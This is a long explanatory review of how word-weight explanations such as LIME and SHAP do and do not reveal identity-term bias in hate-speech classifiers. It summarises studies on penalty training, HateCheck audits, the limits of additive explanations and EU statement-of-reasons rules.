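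Newer language models also classify texts about some groups more accurately than texts about others. *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5-mini's labels with human labels for about 7,800 machine-written texts. The model labelled 748 harmless texts as hateful and 270 hateful texts as harmless. Its F1 score was 0.96 for texts about Christians, 0.76 for texts about Black people and 0.75 for texts about Asian people.

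A large weight on an identity term is evidence of bias only if it helps to predict what the classifier does with harmless posts. Even a good classifier should respond strongly to "Muslims" in "I hate Muslims", because the label depends on the group.

### Identity terms in the Gab classifiers

Kennedy and colleagues found their twenty-five identity terms among the words with the top coefficients in a bag-of-words model. They looked for the same pattern in BERT using Sampling-and-Occlusion, rather than LIME or SHAP. This method hides a word while varying its neighbours. They then averaged each word's weight over the Gab test posts.

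Just under half of the top twenty words were slurs. The others included "jews", "islam", "muslim", "mexican" and "homosexuality". "Nitrous" and "niro" were also on the list, probably because BERT's tokenizer splits them into pieces that begin like a common racist slur.

Many of those test posts were hateful, so the ranking could not show whether BERT was misusing the identity terms. Kennedy and colleagues therefore collected 12,500 *New York Times* articles, balanced across the twenty-five terms. They assumed the articles contained no hate speech outside quotations, so any flag would be a mistake. BERT flagged 22% of the articles and the bag-of-words model flagged 24%. One text that BERT flagged said that for many Africans the most threatening kind of ethnic hatred is "black against black".

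The articles are a useful check because they don't depend on any explanation method. But a classifier that never flagged anything would score 100% on them, so the result means little without a score on real hate speech.

### Penalising the weights during training

The simplest remedy is to delete the identity terms from every post, both in training and in use. The classifier then can't tell "I hate women" from "I hate oranges". Kennedy and colleagues instead kept the words and trained BERT to minimise

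classification error + α × Σ (weight of each identity term)²

where the weights come from Sampling-and-Occlusion and α sets the strength of the penalty. They also tried plain occlusion, which hides the word without varying its neighbours. Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick (2021), in *Reproducibility Report*, later repeated most of the experiments. The table shows the F1 score on Gab posts and the share of news articles that BERT correctly left unflagged:

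| Training | F1, original | News, original | F1, repeat | News, repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 67.9 | 77.8% | 60.1 | 70.5% |
| Identity terms deleted | 63.4 | 89.8% | 57.8 | 84.4% |
| Penalty, α = 0.1 | 69.5 | 83.2% | 64.2 | 74.6% |
| Penalty, α = 1 | 66.7 | 90.1% | not run | not run |
| Penalty on plain occlusion, α = 0.1 | 64.1 | 89.4% | 56.5 | 90.2% |

In the original experiment, the stronger penalty removed more than half of the false alarms on news articles and lowered F1 by about one point. Deleting the words worked just as well on the news articles but lowered F1 by 4.5 points. Most of that drop came from lower recall, meaning that BERT missed more of the hateful posts.

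The repeat only partly supports the idea. The weaker penalty improved both scores again, but the gain on news articles was about four points, and results for the same method typically varied by about five points between runs. Purohit and colleagues did not test the stronger penalty on the Gab data, so the rise to 90.1% there is unconfirmed. They did test it on posts from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. Kennedy and colleagues had reported a rise from 92.3% to 95.4% for that classifier, but the repeat found a slight fall, from 91.9% to 90.9%.

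After such training, the identity terms had lower weights. "Muslim" fell by 1,855 places in BERT's ranking and "homosexuality" by 1,368. These drops alone are weak evidence of a fairer classifier, because the training pushed those weights down directly. Some of the words that replaced them in the top twenty make sense, such as "traitor" and "poisoned". Others, such as "stayed" and "ought", have no obvious connection with hatred, so the classifier may have replaced some bad clues with others.

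### Necessity and sufficiency of a word

Balkır and colleagues think that a single weight blurs two different claims. One is that the prediction would change if the word changed, which makes the word necessary. The other is that the prediction would stay the same as long as the word remained, which makes it sufficient. They define each as a probability over texts similar to the original:

necessity = P(the flag disappears when another word replaces this one), for flagged texts that contain the word

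sufficiency = P(the flag appears when this word is put in), for unflagged texts that lack the word

(This sufficiency belongs to a single word and is better or worse depending on the word. It is unrelated to the sufficiency score of a rationale.)

In a good classifier, "women" in "I hate women" should have high necessity and low sufficiency. High sufficiency would mean that the classifier also flags harmless sentences about women, and low necessity would mean that it flags hostility towards anything. If necessity is measured by changing only one word and sufficiency by keeping only one word, "hate" and "women" each have a necessity of 1 and a sufficiency of 0 in Model A, but a necessity of 0 and a sufficiency of 1 in Model B. SHAP gives each word 0.4 in both models.

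To estimate necessity, the software makes copies of the text in which it hides the word and a random selection of other words, fills the gaps and checks whether the flag disappears. Each copy is weighted in proportion to 1/k, where k is the number of changed words, so a copy in which only "women" changes gets four times the weight of one in which "women" and three other words change. To estimate sufficiency, the software keeps the word, changes others and compares the result with a baseline prediction. Copies that keep little besides the word get the most weight. The software makes about 100 copies per word for each measure.

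The language model that fills the gaps turned "I hate [group]" into sentences such as "I hate surprises" and "This is a subreddit I hate." The quality of the sentences fell as the number of gaps rose. When Balkır and colleagues used mask tokens instead, the values changed but the overall pattern did not, so mask tokens, which take less computation, may be good enough for a first check.

One of their examples shows why it helps to measure both necessity and sufficiency. A BERT classifier correctly flagged both "These women disgust me so much" and the same sentence about Muslims. In the first, "disgust" had a necessity of 0.96, so replacing it nearly always removed the flag. In the second, its necessity was only 0.20, because "Muslims" had a sufficiency of 1, meaning that the classifier kept the flag almost regardless of the other words in the sentence.

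### Six classifiers and HateCheck

To see whether these numbers predict real mistakes, Balkır and colleagues used HateCheck, a test suite that Röttger and colleagues published in 2021. Its sentences come from templates such as "I hate [identity]" and "I love [identity]", each with a known correct label. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) also uses the suite, auditing four language models on its 3,728 English test cases.

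Balkır and colleagues trained six BERT classifiers on posts from three datasets, known by their first authors as Founta, Davidson and Vidgen. For each dataset, one classifier learned to detect hate speech and the other to detect abuse of any kind. They calculated the word scores on openly hateful sentences about women and Muslims, using only sentences that the classifier had correctly flagged. Separately, they counted how often each classifier flagged neutral or positive sentences about the same groups, such as "I live with two [identity]". These are the averages for "Muslims":

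| Classifier | SHAP | LIME | Necessity | Sufficiency | Harmless sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founta, hate | 0.84 | 0.013 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 78% |
| Founta, abuse | 0.39 | 0.042 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 78% |
| Davidson, hate | 0.89 | −0.002 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 78% |
| Davidson, abuse | 0.37 | −0.032 | 0.83 | 0.41 | 22% |
| Vidgen, hate | 0.95 | 0.042 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 82% |
| Vidgen, abuse | 0.75 | 0.087 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 96% |

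The Founta and Davidson abuse classifiers had almost equal SHAP values despite very different error rates. Their sufficiency scores, 0.82 and 0.41, do reflect the difference. In the Founta hate classifier, "women" had a SHAP value of 0.36, but the classifier flagged only one of the 45 harmless sentences about women. Across the three classifiers, nearly the same SHAP value went with error rates of 2%, 22% and 78%.

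SHAP was still useful for comparing groups within a single classifier, though not for comparing classifiers. In all six classifiers, the group with the higher SHAP value also had more false alarms, so the values would have correctly indicated whether a given classifier treated Muslims worse than women. However, the six classifiers share three datasets, so this is weaker evidence than six independent successes would be.

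Across all twelve combinations of classifier and group, the share of harmless sentences flagged correlates at 0.95 with sufficiency, 0.76 with SHAP and 0.62 with LIME. Sufficiency has a built-in advantage, because keeping "Muslims" and replacing the rest with harmless words produces almost the same thing as a harmless sentence about Muslims. Its correlation is therefore high partly because the two tests are so similar. The result also suggests that anyone with a few dozen harmless sentences about a group can skip the explanation and count how many the classifier flags.

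The Davidson hate classifier flagged 78% of harmless sentences about Muslims, but LIME gave the word "Muslims" an average weight of −0.002. That looks wrong, because LIME should give a weight near 1 to a word that decides the score by itself, and "Muslims" came close to doing so in this classifier. Large positive and negative weights can't have cancelled out, since the standard deviation was only 0.057. Balkır and colleagues conclude that LIME could not capture the bias, but a fault in how they ran it or collected its weights seems at least as likely, so this result is weak evidence against LIME in general.

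Low necessity predicted the opposite mistake. The Founta abuse classifier had the lowest necessity for both identity terms, and it flagged 37% of sentences that expressed disgust at objects, such as "I really can't stand cauliflower." The Vidgen hate classifier had the highest necessity for both terms and flagged none. (The Founta classifier also flagged 72% of abusive sentences aimed at individuals, but "I will hurt you" is abuse, so those flags are correct for a classifier with that purpose.)

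These results come from 2022 models, with one training run per classifier, and cover short template sentences about two groups. In *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025), the language model Llama-3 wrongly flagged 15% of HateCheck's positive mentions of groups and 8% of its neutral ones, averaged over several definitions of hate speech. Both rates are far below the 78% for Muslims, but they also cover other groups. However, Llama-3 wrongly flagged 94% of posts that quote hate speech to oppose it.

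### Finding biased predictions

Wang and colleagues tested the link between word weights and bias on a larger scale, with real comments that mention race, gender or religion. They used sixteen variants of explanation methods, including Kernel SHAP but not LIME. They left out comments with slurs against a group, because a slur can be a good reason to call a comment toxic.

Their measure of bias for one comment is called individual unfairness:

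unfairness = | f(x) − average of f(x with another group swapped in) |

Here f is the probability of the label the classifier predicted. If a comment about a Black neighbour gets a toxicity score of 0.7 and the same comment about a white neighbour gets 0.4, the unfairness is 0.3. Wang and colleagues took the largest identity-term weight in each comment, positive or negative, and calculated how closely these weights correlated with unfairness across comments. A correlation near 1 would mean that sorting comments by this weight puts the most biased predictions at one end.

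For comments about race, the table shows results for BERT and Qwen3-4B, a small language model prompted without further training. The DecompX method tracks each token's contribution through BERT's layers.

| Method | Comprehensiveness, BERT | Correlation with unfairness, BERT | Correlation with unfairness, Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out, ignoring signs | 0.8 | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| Leave-one-out | 13.2 | 0.62 | 0.27 |
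| Attention | 4.5 | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Size of the gradient | 4.8 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| DecompX | 16.1 | 0.40 | not tested |
| Kernel SHAP | 6.0 | 0.21 | 0.02 |

The best methods are clearly useful on BERT and weaker on Qwen3-4B. Kernel SHAP ranks thirteenth of fifteen methods on BERT, and on Qwen3-4B it scores no better than random numbers would. Wang and colleagues averaged the absolute values of several correlations, so even random numbers would score slightly above zero.

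The likely reason is too little computation. Kernel SHAP took 0.14 seconds to explain a comment on BERT, while leave-one-out, which needs only about one run per token, took 0.33 seconds. Kernel SHAP therefore probably ran BERT on fewer altered copies of the comment than the comment had tokens, and weights estimated from so few copies are mostly noise. The table is a good reason not to run Kernel SHAP with this little computation, but it doesn't show how well accurate Shapley values would find bias.

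The unfairness measure also captures only part of the problem. A classifier that flagged every mention of Muslims, Christians and Jews would have an unfairness of zero for religion, because swapping one group for another would change nothing. Large weights on its identity terms would be correct, but they would look like mistakes in this test. The classifier's bias would show up on HateCheck's harmless sentences.

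When a word can be swapped, replacing it and rerunning the classifier is a direct test that takes less compute than most explanations, since it needs only one extra run for each alternative group. Word weights are more helpful when the word has no natural substitute, or when nobody had thought to test a group until an auditor noticed it among the highlighted words.

### Faithfulness scores and bias

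A method's faithfulness score was a poor predictor of whether it finds bias. DecompX had the best comprehensiveness on BERT but only a middling correlation with unfairness, while leave-one-out without signs had the best correlation despite nearly the worst comprehensiveness.

In that last case, dropping the signs mixes words that support the label with words that oppose it, so removing the "top" words no longer lowers the score much. This affects comprehensiveness, which depends on the ranking of all the words, but not a bias check that looks only at the size of one word's weight. Wang and colleagues add that comprehensiveness measures the effect of removing a word, while unfairness measures the effect of replacing it with another group. They advise against choosing a method for bias checks by its faithfulness score.

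In a small study, six annotators looked at explanations of 48 correct predictions and rated how far each prediction seemed to rely on racial bias. Their ratings correlated with unfairness at 0.43 for leave-one-out without signs, 0.40 for attention and 0.25 for Kernel SHAP. Four of the six found explanations without signs more helpful because they contained less distracting detail. With only 48 predictions, the order of the methods could easily change in another sample.

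Asking a language model whether its own prediction was biased worked less well than measuring gradients on identity terms. Qwen3-4B flagged 86 of its 4,000 predictions as biased, and those 86 were less unfair on average than the rest. GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model, judged the same predictions better, but flagging the half of predictions with the largest gradients on identity terms still separated fair from unfair ones more clearly.

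### Choosing and training fairer classifiers

Weights can pick out biased predictions, and Wang and colleagues tested whether they can also pick out the least biased classifier. They used seven versions of BERT, six of which they had trained with different methods for reducing bias. They ranked the versions by the average size of the weights on identity terms and compared this with a ranking by unfairness on new comments.

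No explanation method was consistently as good as measuring unfairness directly on a few hundred other comments. For the prompted language models, the direct measurement ranked all the candidates correctly. Wang and colleagues suggest that training against bias also changes how a classifier's explanations behave, so weights from two versions aren't on a common scale. Balkır and colleagues' SHAP values fit this suggestion well, since they ranked the two groups correctly within every classifier but were unreliable for comparing classifiers.

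Penalizing the weights of identity terms during training had better results. Wang and colleagues did this, as Kennedy and colleagues had, but with several explanation methods. They left out Kernel SHAP because training needs gradients of the weights, which it doesn't easily provide. With integrated gradients, one version of the penalty lowered BERT's average unfairness on comments about race from 3.6 to 3.0 percentage points, while accuracy fell from 79.0% to 78.4%. Other methods in the experiment reduced unfairness further. The penalty also narrowed the gap between groups in how often BERT missed toxic comments.

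They chose the strength of the penalty based on both fairness and accuracy, which may be why they succeeded where an earlier study that looked only at accuracy did not. But no remedy helped on every measure, so someone who reports only one fairness measure can make almost any of these methods look successful. For example, adding copies of the training comments with the groups swapped cut unfairness for race from 3.2 to 0.5 points, but it increased the gap in false alarms between Black and white people from 0.5 to 5.9 points.

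Developers can also build a classifier whose explanations hide its reliance on sensitive words, so low weights don't show that a model is unbiased if its developers had a reason to hide bias.

### Explanations that are better for one group

Using word weights to audit for bias assumes that the explanations are equally good for every group. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with LIME, SHAP and four gradient methods on five language models. Most of the texts were pairs that differed only in gender, such as "She is cynically false about her childhood" and the same sentence with "he" and "his". The tasks were identifying the gender, recognising a stereotype and predicting reoffending, and did not include hate speech detection.

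They compared the explanations for men and women on seven measures, including comprehensiveness, sufficiency and how much an explanation changed after a tiny change to the input. Of the 5,040 comparisons, 72% showed a statistically significant difference, and 55% showed a difference of at least 0.2 standard deviations, which is usually considered small. Differences of at least that size appeared in 59% of the comparisons for SHAP and 57% for LIME. Neither gender always had the better explanations.

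Dhaini and colleagues also trained two models from scratch on perfectly balanced sentence pairs, and more than 80% of the comparisons still showed a significant difference. They conclude that the explanation methods themselves contribute to the difference.

Comprehensiveness depends on the classifier as well as the explanation, so a gap between genders doesn't by itself show that the explanations are worse for one of them. Suppose a classifier labels a sentence "female" if it contains "she" and "male" otherwise. Deleting "she" changes the label, but deleting "he" has no effect, so even a perfect explanation would have high comprehensiveness for sentences about women and none for sentences about men. A classifier can learn such a default even from balanced data. Dhaini and colleagues found that, for a given model, the different explanation methods often favoured the same gender, which suggests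 that the model is the source. The differences are real, and an auditor should expect them, but they may be poor evidence of the quality of LIME or SHAP.

*Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert, 2026) measured how well explanations of BERT's predictions matched the words that HateXplain's annotators had marked. With SHAP, the average AUPRC was 0.45 for posts about Arabs and 0.37 for posts about Jews, the highest and lowest of eight groups. The differences between groups were not statistically significant with SHAP (p = 0.10), but they were with integrated gradients, whose averages ranged from 0.47 for refugees to 0.58 for women.

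These figures measure plausibility, so a lower score for one group doesn't mean the explanations describe the classifier less accurately. Part of the gap may come from the length of the human rationales, because a random ranking of the words has an AUPRC roughly equal to the share of words that annotators marked. Groups whose posts have longer rationales therefore start with an advantage. Smaller groups, such as refugees, also have noisier averages. Talukdar and colleagues reduced the SHAP gap from 0.07 to 0.02 by training RoBERTa on the human rationales while discouraging it from encoding which group a post was about. Moderators might then see equally convincing highlighting for every group, but they would still need harmless test sentences to check whether the classifier treats the groups equally.

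## When is a word weight not a reason for the decision?

Suppose a platform removes the post "I hate women" and shows its author the word "women" in red. The author could take this to mean that the word raised the classifier's score, that the post would have stayed up without the word, or that the word is why the post breaks a rule. LIME and SHAP measure only the word's influence on the score, and only relative to the baseline that replaces the hidden words.

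A word can influence the score even if deleting it wouldn't change the decision, or if it isn't why the post breaks the rule. In Model B, where either "hate" or "women" is enough for a high score, SHAP gives each word 0.4, but the post would still be flagged if only one were deleted. A classifier that reacts to every mention of women would also flag the post, and SHAP would correctly give "women" all the weight and "hate" none. The post would still break the rule because it expresses hatred of a protected group, not because it mentions one.

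Word weights can change when a platform retrains its classifier, but the justification for a decision doesn't, because it depends on the post, its context and the rule. In a credit scoring example from *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), SHAP ranks income first in about half of 20 retrained models and the debt-to-income ratio first in the other half. The paper proves that when inputs are strongly correlated, no ranking can be faithful to each model, stable across retraining and free of ties all at once. It doesn't attribute the instability to an error in SHAP, which computes the right values for each model. Two insults that usually appear together could also swap ranks after retraining, even though the rule against them stayed the same.

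### Negation

Suppose a classifier gives a text a hate score of 0.9 if it contains "hate" and "women" without "not", and 0.1 otherwise. It handles "I do not hate women" correctly. With deletion as the baseline, the SHAP values for that sentence are 0.13 for "hate", 0.13 for "women" and −0.27 for "not". They sum to zero because the full text and the empty text both score 0.1.

| Text | Classifier's score | Base value plus SHAP values |
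|---|---|---|
| I do not hate women | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| I do hate women | 0.9 | 0.37 |
| I do not hate | 0.1 | −0.03 |
| I do | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The highlighting shows that "not" counts against the label, but it can't show that "not" works by cancelling "hate women". Anyone who uses the weights to predict the score without "not" will therefore expect 0.37 and no flag. LIME has the same problem. In a long post with a very large bandwidth, its weights are about 0.16 for "hate", 0.16 for "women" and −0.24 for "not".

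Averaging a word's weights over many posts can completely hide the effect of negation. Suppose the classifier also flags "I do not like women", but only when the post contains all three of "not", "like" and "women". Each of these words then has a SHAP value of 0.27. The average value of "not" over the two posts is zero, even though deleting it would reverse both decisions.

### Quotation and counter speech

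The post "'Women can't drive' is a silly thing to say" rejects a stereotype. Classifiers often get such posts wrong. Llama-3 misclassified 94% of HateCheck's quotations of hate speech. A classifier that flagged this post would probably give high weights to "women can't drive", and a moderator might find that convincing, because the words would be objectionable if the writer meant them. The classifier's mistake would be ignoring "silly thing to say". The near-zero weights on those words are the best evidence of this, but highlighting leaves them uncoloured, and readers rarely look there.

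LIME can't assign a weight to the quotation marks either, because its standard software splits the text at punctuation and never deletes the marks. SHAP can, because each quotation mark is a token in BERT's input.

Sometimes the context that matters is in another post. Böck and colleagues trained one of their counter speech classifiers on a dataset that pairs hateful tweets with replies, but used only the replies. Their example of LIME highlighting, from a separate YouTube dataset, is a comment that begins "no you are wrong there are over 70 sects in islam". It counts as counter speech because of the remark it answers, which the classifier wasn't given. LIME can highlight words in the comment, such as "wrong" or "sects", but it can't give a weight to the missing remark. Their YouTube classifier was right 73% of the time on a nearly balanced test set, so a comment's words alone carry some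 information about whether it opposes hate, though they don't explain why it does.

### Reclaimed slurs

Many gay people use "queer" proudly, but some people still use it as an insult. "You queers sing so well" could be a compliment from one member of a gay choir to the rest, or a taunt from a stranger. If the classifier reads only the text, both get the same score and the same word weights. A rule that permits reclaimed slurs depends on who is speaking to whom, so even a perfectly faithful explanation of this classifier would leave out the information needed to tell whether the sentence breaks the rule.

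The surrounding words sometimes suggest that a slur is reclaimed. In "We're a queer choir and proud of it", "we" and "proud" are better read as changing the meaning of "queer" than as friendly words outweighing an insult. SHAP might give "queer" a positive weight and the other two words negative ones, but as with negation, separate weights can't distinguish the two readings. Comparing the classifier's scores for matched sentences can distinguish them, and HateCheck includes test cases for both reclaimed slurs and negated hate.

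### Hate without a hostile word

"You're good at maths for a girl" is demeaning, though none of its words is demeaning on its own. Suppose a classifier scores a sentence 0.9 when "good", "maths", "for" and "girl" are all present, and 0.1 otherwise. SHAP splits the 0.8 difference equally, so each of the four words gets a weight of 0.2. If the pattern needed eight words, each would get 0.1. The highlighting on each word therefore gets paler as the pattern gets longer, even though the classifier's score is still 0.9.

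The weight on "good" correctly measures the word's influence on the classifier's decision, but it would be absurd to justify the decision by pointing to that word. The post is objectionable because it implies that girls are usually bad at maths, and no word in it states that. Risch and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about "She looks like a horse".

Kennedy and colleagues give a harder example from Gab. The post reports that Donald Trump drew criticism for using a vulgar insult about Haiti, El Salvador and Africa, then adds, "He was simply speaking the truth." The first sentence could come from a newspaper, and the second is harmless alone. Readers need background knowledge and must connect the two sentences to recognise the prejudice, which Kennedy and colleagues judged to be beyond even their improved classifiers. If a classifier did flag the post, a high weight on the vulgar word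 would look like a good explanation, but the classifier might flag any news report that quoted the remark.

Explanations are even less useful when the classifier misses implicit hate. Balkır and colleagues explain only flagged posts, because it is hard to say why "I would like some coffee" is not hate speech. But someone who reported the remark about maths might reasonably want to know why the platform left it up, and weights near zero would show only that no word moved the score much.

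### What an additive explanation leaves out

Any explanation that gives each word one weight can be used as an additive model. When some words are deleted from the post, the model predicts the classifier's score by adding the weights of the remaining words to the base value. A 23-word post has more than eight million possible versions with different words deleted, and the model has only 24 numbers from which to predict all their scores. It can predict them all exactly only if the words don't interact.

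*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) shows how interactions mislead people, using a model that predicts heart disease. A doctor who sees that SHAP values for age rise between ages 43 and 53 might conclude that a 43-year-old patient's predicted risk would be higher if the patient were older. In one example, the SHAP values rose with age among similar patients, but the patient's predicted risk fell when only age increased, probably because changing the age also changed the SHAP values of other inputs. The same happens with posts. Model A needs both "hate" and "women", so replacing "women" with "oranges" also reduces the SHAP value of "hate" to zero.

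An additive explanation can still be accurate for small changes to one text. Günther and colleagues prove that an additive model fits well in that neighbourhood if each SHAP value depends almost entirely on its own input. With d inputs, if the variance in each value that its own input doesn't explain is at most ε, the mean squared error is at most d²ε. To guarantee a typical error of at most 0.1 for altered copies of a 20-word post, each word's SHAP value could vary by only about 0.005 in response to the other words. The real error may be much smaller than the bound.

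Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, argue that transformers are particularly unsuited to additive explanations. Their proof uses texts that repeat one word. If an additive model gives "perfect" log-odds of 1.5, it must give "perfect perfect" 3.0. But a transformer's attention takes a weighted average of the tokens, and the average of identical items is the same however many there are. Repeating the word therefore can't increase the output, even in a network with many layers. The only additive models a transformer can represent are those whose output is constant or depends only on the first token.

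The proof leaves out positional embeddings, the numbers that encode each token's position in BERT. With these, a network could in principle count the repetitions. Leemann and colleagues argue that learning to undo the averaging for every possible text would take an unrealistically large network. BERT's special front token also complicates the proof, because its share of the attention can shrink as a word repeats, so the average can change.

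The experiments are therefore more convincing than the proof. Leemann and colleagues created texts from a ten-word vocabulary in which the log-odds were a sum of word scores, and trained unmodified BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 on them. When a text repeated "perfect", the transformers' outputs stayed almost constant, while a simpler kind of network came close to the correct sum. SHAP values for BERT and GPT-2 were above the true score of 1.5 in short texts and below it in long ones. The weights were therefore a bad guide to the rule behind the data, though they may still have been faithful to the networks, which had not learned that additive rule.

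The theorem covers all possible texts, whereas LIME needs a classifier to be roughly additive only near one post. Leemann and colleagues also tested this local case by removing up to ten random tokens from a text and using each explanation to predict the change in the output. Their own method, SLALOM, had up to 70% less squared error than the best competitor in a group that included LIME and Kernel SHAP. It gives each token a value v, the log-odds the token would have alone, and an importance s, which determines how much it counts beside other tokens:

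log-odds = Σ αᵢvᵢ, where αᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σ exp(sⱼ)

SLALOM's advantage is in predicting the size of changes. In a test on film reviews that used only the ranking of the tokens, SLALOM, LIME and SHAP were practically tied for BERT, at 0.023, 0.024 and 0.026. SLALOM takes 3.8 seconds per text, compared with 3.9 for LIME and 11.6 for SHAP.

SLALOM can't describe the interaction that matters most for hate speech. Its score is a weighted average of token values, so it can't exceed the highest of them. In Model A, every word alone has negative log-odds, so SLALOM would give "I hate women" negative log-odds too, although Model A scores it 0.9. Leemann and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't cover the meaning of phrases.

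### The impossibility theorems

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines whether someone who sees only an attribution can tell how the model responds to changes in one input, such as whether a higher income would raise or lower an applicant's score. Its theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its weights add up to the difference between the model's output and its baseline output. It is linear if, in a model without interactions, each input's weight depends only on that input's part of the model. SHAP and integrated gradients meet both conditions.

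For any such method, any two candidate behaviours and any rule for choosing between them,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the worst-case chance of recognising one behaviour, and specificity is the worst-case chance of recognising the other. A rule guaranteed to recognise the first at least 80% of the time could recognise the second as little as 20% of the time, which is no better than guessing without the attribution. The proof constructs two models that behave differently near the input but receive the same attribution, because their differences elsewhere offset the difference near the input.

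The theorem assumes that the class of models is flexible enough to include these constructions and that the baseline reaches beyond the neighbourhood. It also assumes continuous inputs, though Bilodeau and colleagues expect it to extend to inputs with more than a few possible values. A word that is either present or deleted has only two possible values, so the theorem doesn't directly cover deletion.

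A word can also have a large SHAP value even if deleting it from the full post would not lower the probability. SHAP averages the word's effect over all the orders in which the words can be added back, and the word comes last in only 1/n of them, where n is the number of words. The effect of deleting it from the full post therefore has a weight of 1/n in the average. In a ten-word post, the SHAP value would have to exceed 0.9 to guarantee that deleting the word lowers the probability at all.

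The theorem is about the worst case, so explanations of real classifiers may be more reliable. Bilodeau and colleagues checked this by training ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every test. LIME, which the theorem doesn't cover, sometimes did much better on tables but not on images. These tests used small changes to an input, while SHAP compares the input with a distant baseline. Deleting a word is the same kind of change that SHAP makes, so SHAP may do better on posts, as it mostly did in the misogyny benchmark.

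*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2025) defines an explanation as informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of models that the reader still considers possible after seeing the score. Complexity here measures how well the models in the set can fit random labels. By this definition, SHAP is uninformative if the model could be any decision tree, but informative if the tree is known to be shallow. Explanations also become informative if they come with a guarantee of stability over a region around the input.

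They conclude that current explanations of single predictions are "meaningless" without such assurances. Their results concern tabular data, and "meaningless" is too strong for an auditor who can rerun the classifier on altered posts, though it fits a user who receives one highlighted post and knows nothing else about the classifier.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what to find out and then querying the model directly. In one of their examples, checking whether ten continuous inputs affect the output takes about 20,000 runs. This is often far easier with posts, because one extra run shows whether a post would still be flagged without a particular word.

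### Interactions, phrases and rewrites

An explanation can represent interactions if it gives numbers to groups of words as well as to single words. A group's Harsanyi dividend is the part of the score that appears only when the whole group is present. In the negation example, "hate" and "women" have a joint dividend of 0.8, "not", "hate" and "women" have one of −0.8, and every other group has zero. These dividends and the base value of 0.1 describe the classifier exactly. SHAP splits each dividend equally among the group's members, so "hate" gets 0.4 − 0.27 = 0.13.

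A long post has millions of groups of words, so practical methods usually stop at pairs. Shapley interaction values for pairs include a share of the larger groups' dividends. In this example, they are 0.4 for "hate" with "women", and −0.4 for "not" with each of those words. The negative values show that "not" counteracts the other two words, which ordinary SHAP values cannot show. But a 23-word post has 253 pairs, too many to read alongside the text. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) explains only the change from the original input to one version with a different outcome. If the two versions differ in only a few words, there are few groups to consider.

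Phrases are easier to display. Sampling-and-Occlusion, the method Kennedy and colleagues used to measure how strongly identity terms affected BERT's output, can also hide a whole phrase while a language model varies the words around it. It then joins neighbouring words into longer phrases and shows them as a tree with a score at each level. For "I do not hate women", the tree could show a high score for "hate women" and a score near zero for "not hate women", so the reader sees where the meaning changes. This requires a second model and many more runs, since a 23-word post contains 276 unbroken phrases, though the software doesn't have to score them all. The method also helps less when the words that interact are far apart, such as a quotation and its rejection two sentences later.

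Counterfactual rewrites show directly how the classifier behaves. An example where it flags "I hate women" but not "I hate Mondays" is clearer than any word weight. Automatic rewrites are often messier. Balkır and colleagues' language model, given a template calling a group "the dumbest people", produced "I don't believe that American people are the dumbest people." This changes the group and adds a negation, so if the flag disappears, the reader can't tell which change was responsible.

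A single rewrite may also fail to generalise. Günther and colleagues describe a loan applicant who is told to raise her account balance from $4,000 to $14,000. She will assume that $15,000 would also be fine, and that the advice will still hold when she is two years older. With a complex model, both assumptions can be false. They prove that such advice is uninformative if it isn't stable around either the original input or the suggested one. For a post, this means testing several similar rewrites before telling the author what to change.

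Good rewrites have another drawback in moderation, because hostile users can learn from them how to get the same message past the classifier. Balkır and colleagues mention this risk for their own scores.

### What platforms owe users

In the EU, Article 17 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires hosting services, which include social media platforms, to send users a statement of reasons when they remove or restrict a post. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the statement as a tool for understanding decisions and potentially challenging them. Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* reproduces the legal wording, and Logora's *Statement of reasons*, a software vendor's guide, summarises the required contents. Highlighting covers very little of the list:

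| Required content | What a highlighted post provides |
|---|---|
| The restriction and, where relevant, where it applies and for how long | Nothing |
| The facts and circumstances, including where relevant whether the platform acted on a report | The words that moved the score, but not the conversation, the speaker or the report |
| Any use of automation to find the post or make the decision | A hint that a classifier scored the post, but not whether it made the decision |
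| The law or the clause in the platform's terms, and why the post breaches it | Nothing |
| Ways to contest the decision | Nothing |

In its complaint about Facebook, *April 2025 Beschwerde Moderationsentscheidungen gegen Facebook Art. 17 und 24 DSA* (2025), the German civil rights organisation Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte argues that a statement of reasons must identify the specific content and let the user understand the key factual basis for the decision. If the platform considers the content illegal, the statement must also explain why, on the legal ground it cites. Highlighting could help identify a passage in a long post, but the explanation has to come from a person or system that has applied the rule to that passage.

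Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to disclose how they used automation in a decision, but not how much each word contributed to a score. A platform can therefore comply without LIME or SHAP, and their output alone would not be enough. For "I hate women", an adequate statement of reasons might read: "We removed your post because it expresses hatred of women, which our rule on protected groups forbids. Software detected the post and a moderator made the decision. You can appeal to us, use an independent dispute body or go to court."

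Online platforms' statements also go into a public database run by the Commission, as *Trading nuance for scale?* (2025) describes. Researchers can use the database to study how platforms justify their decisions, but not what their classifiers respond to. A platform could accurately justify each removal of a hateful post even if its classifier reacts mainly to the names of groups.

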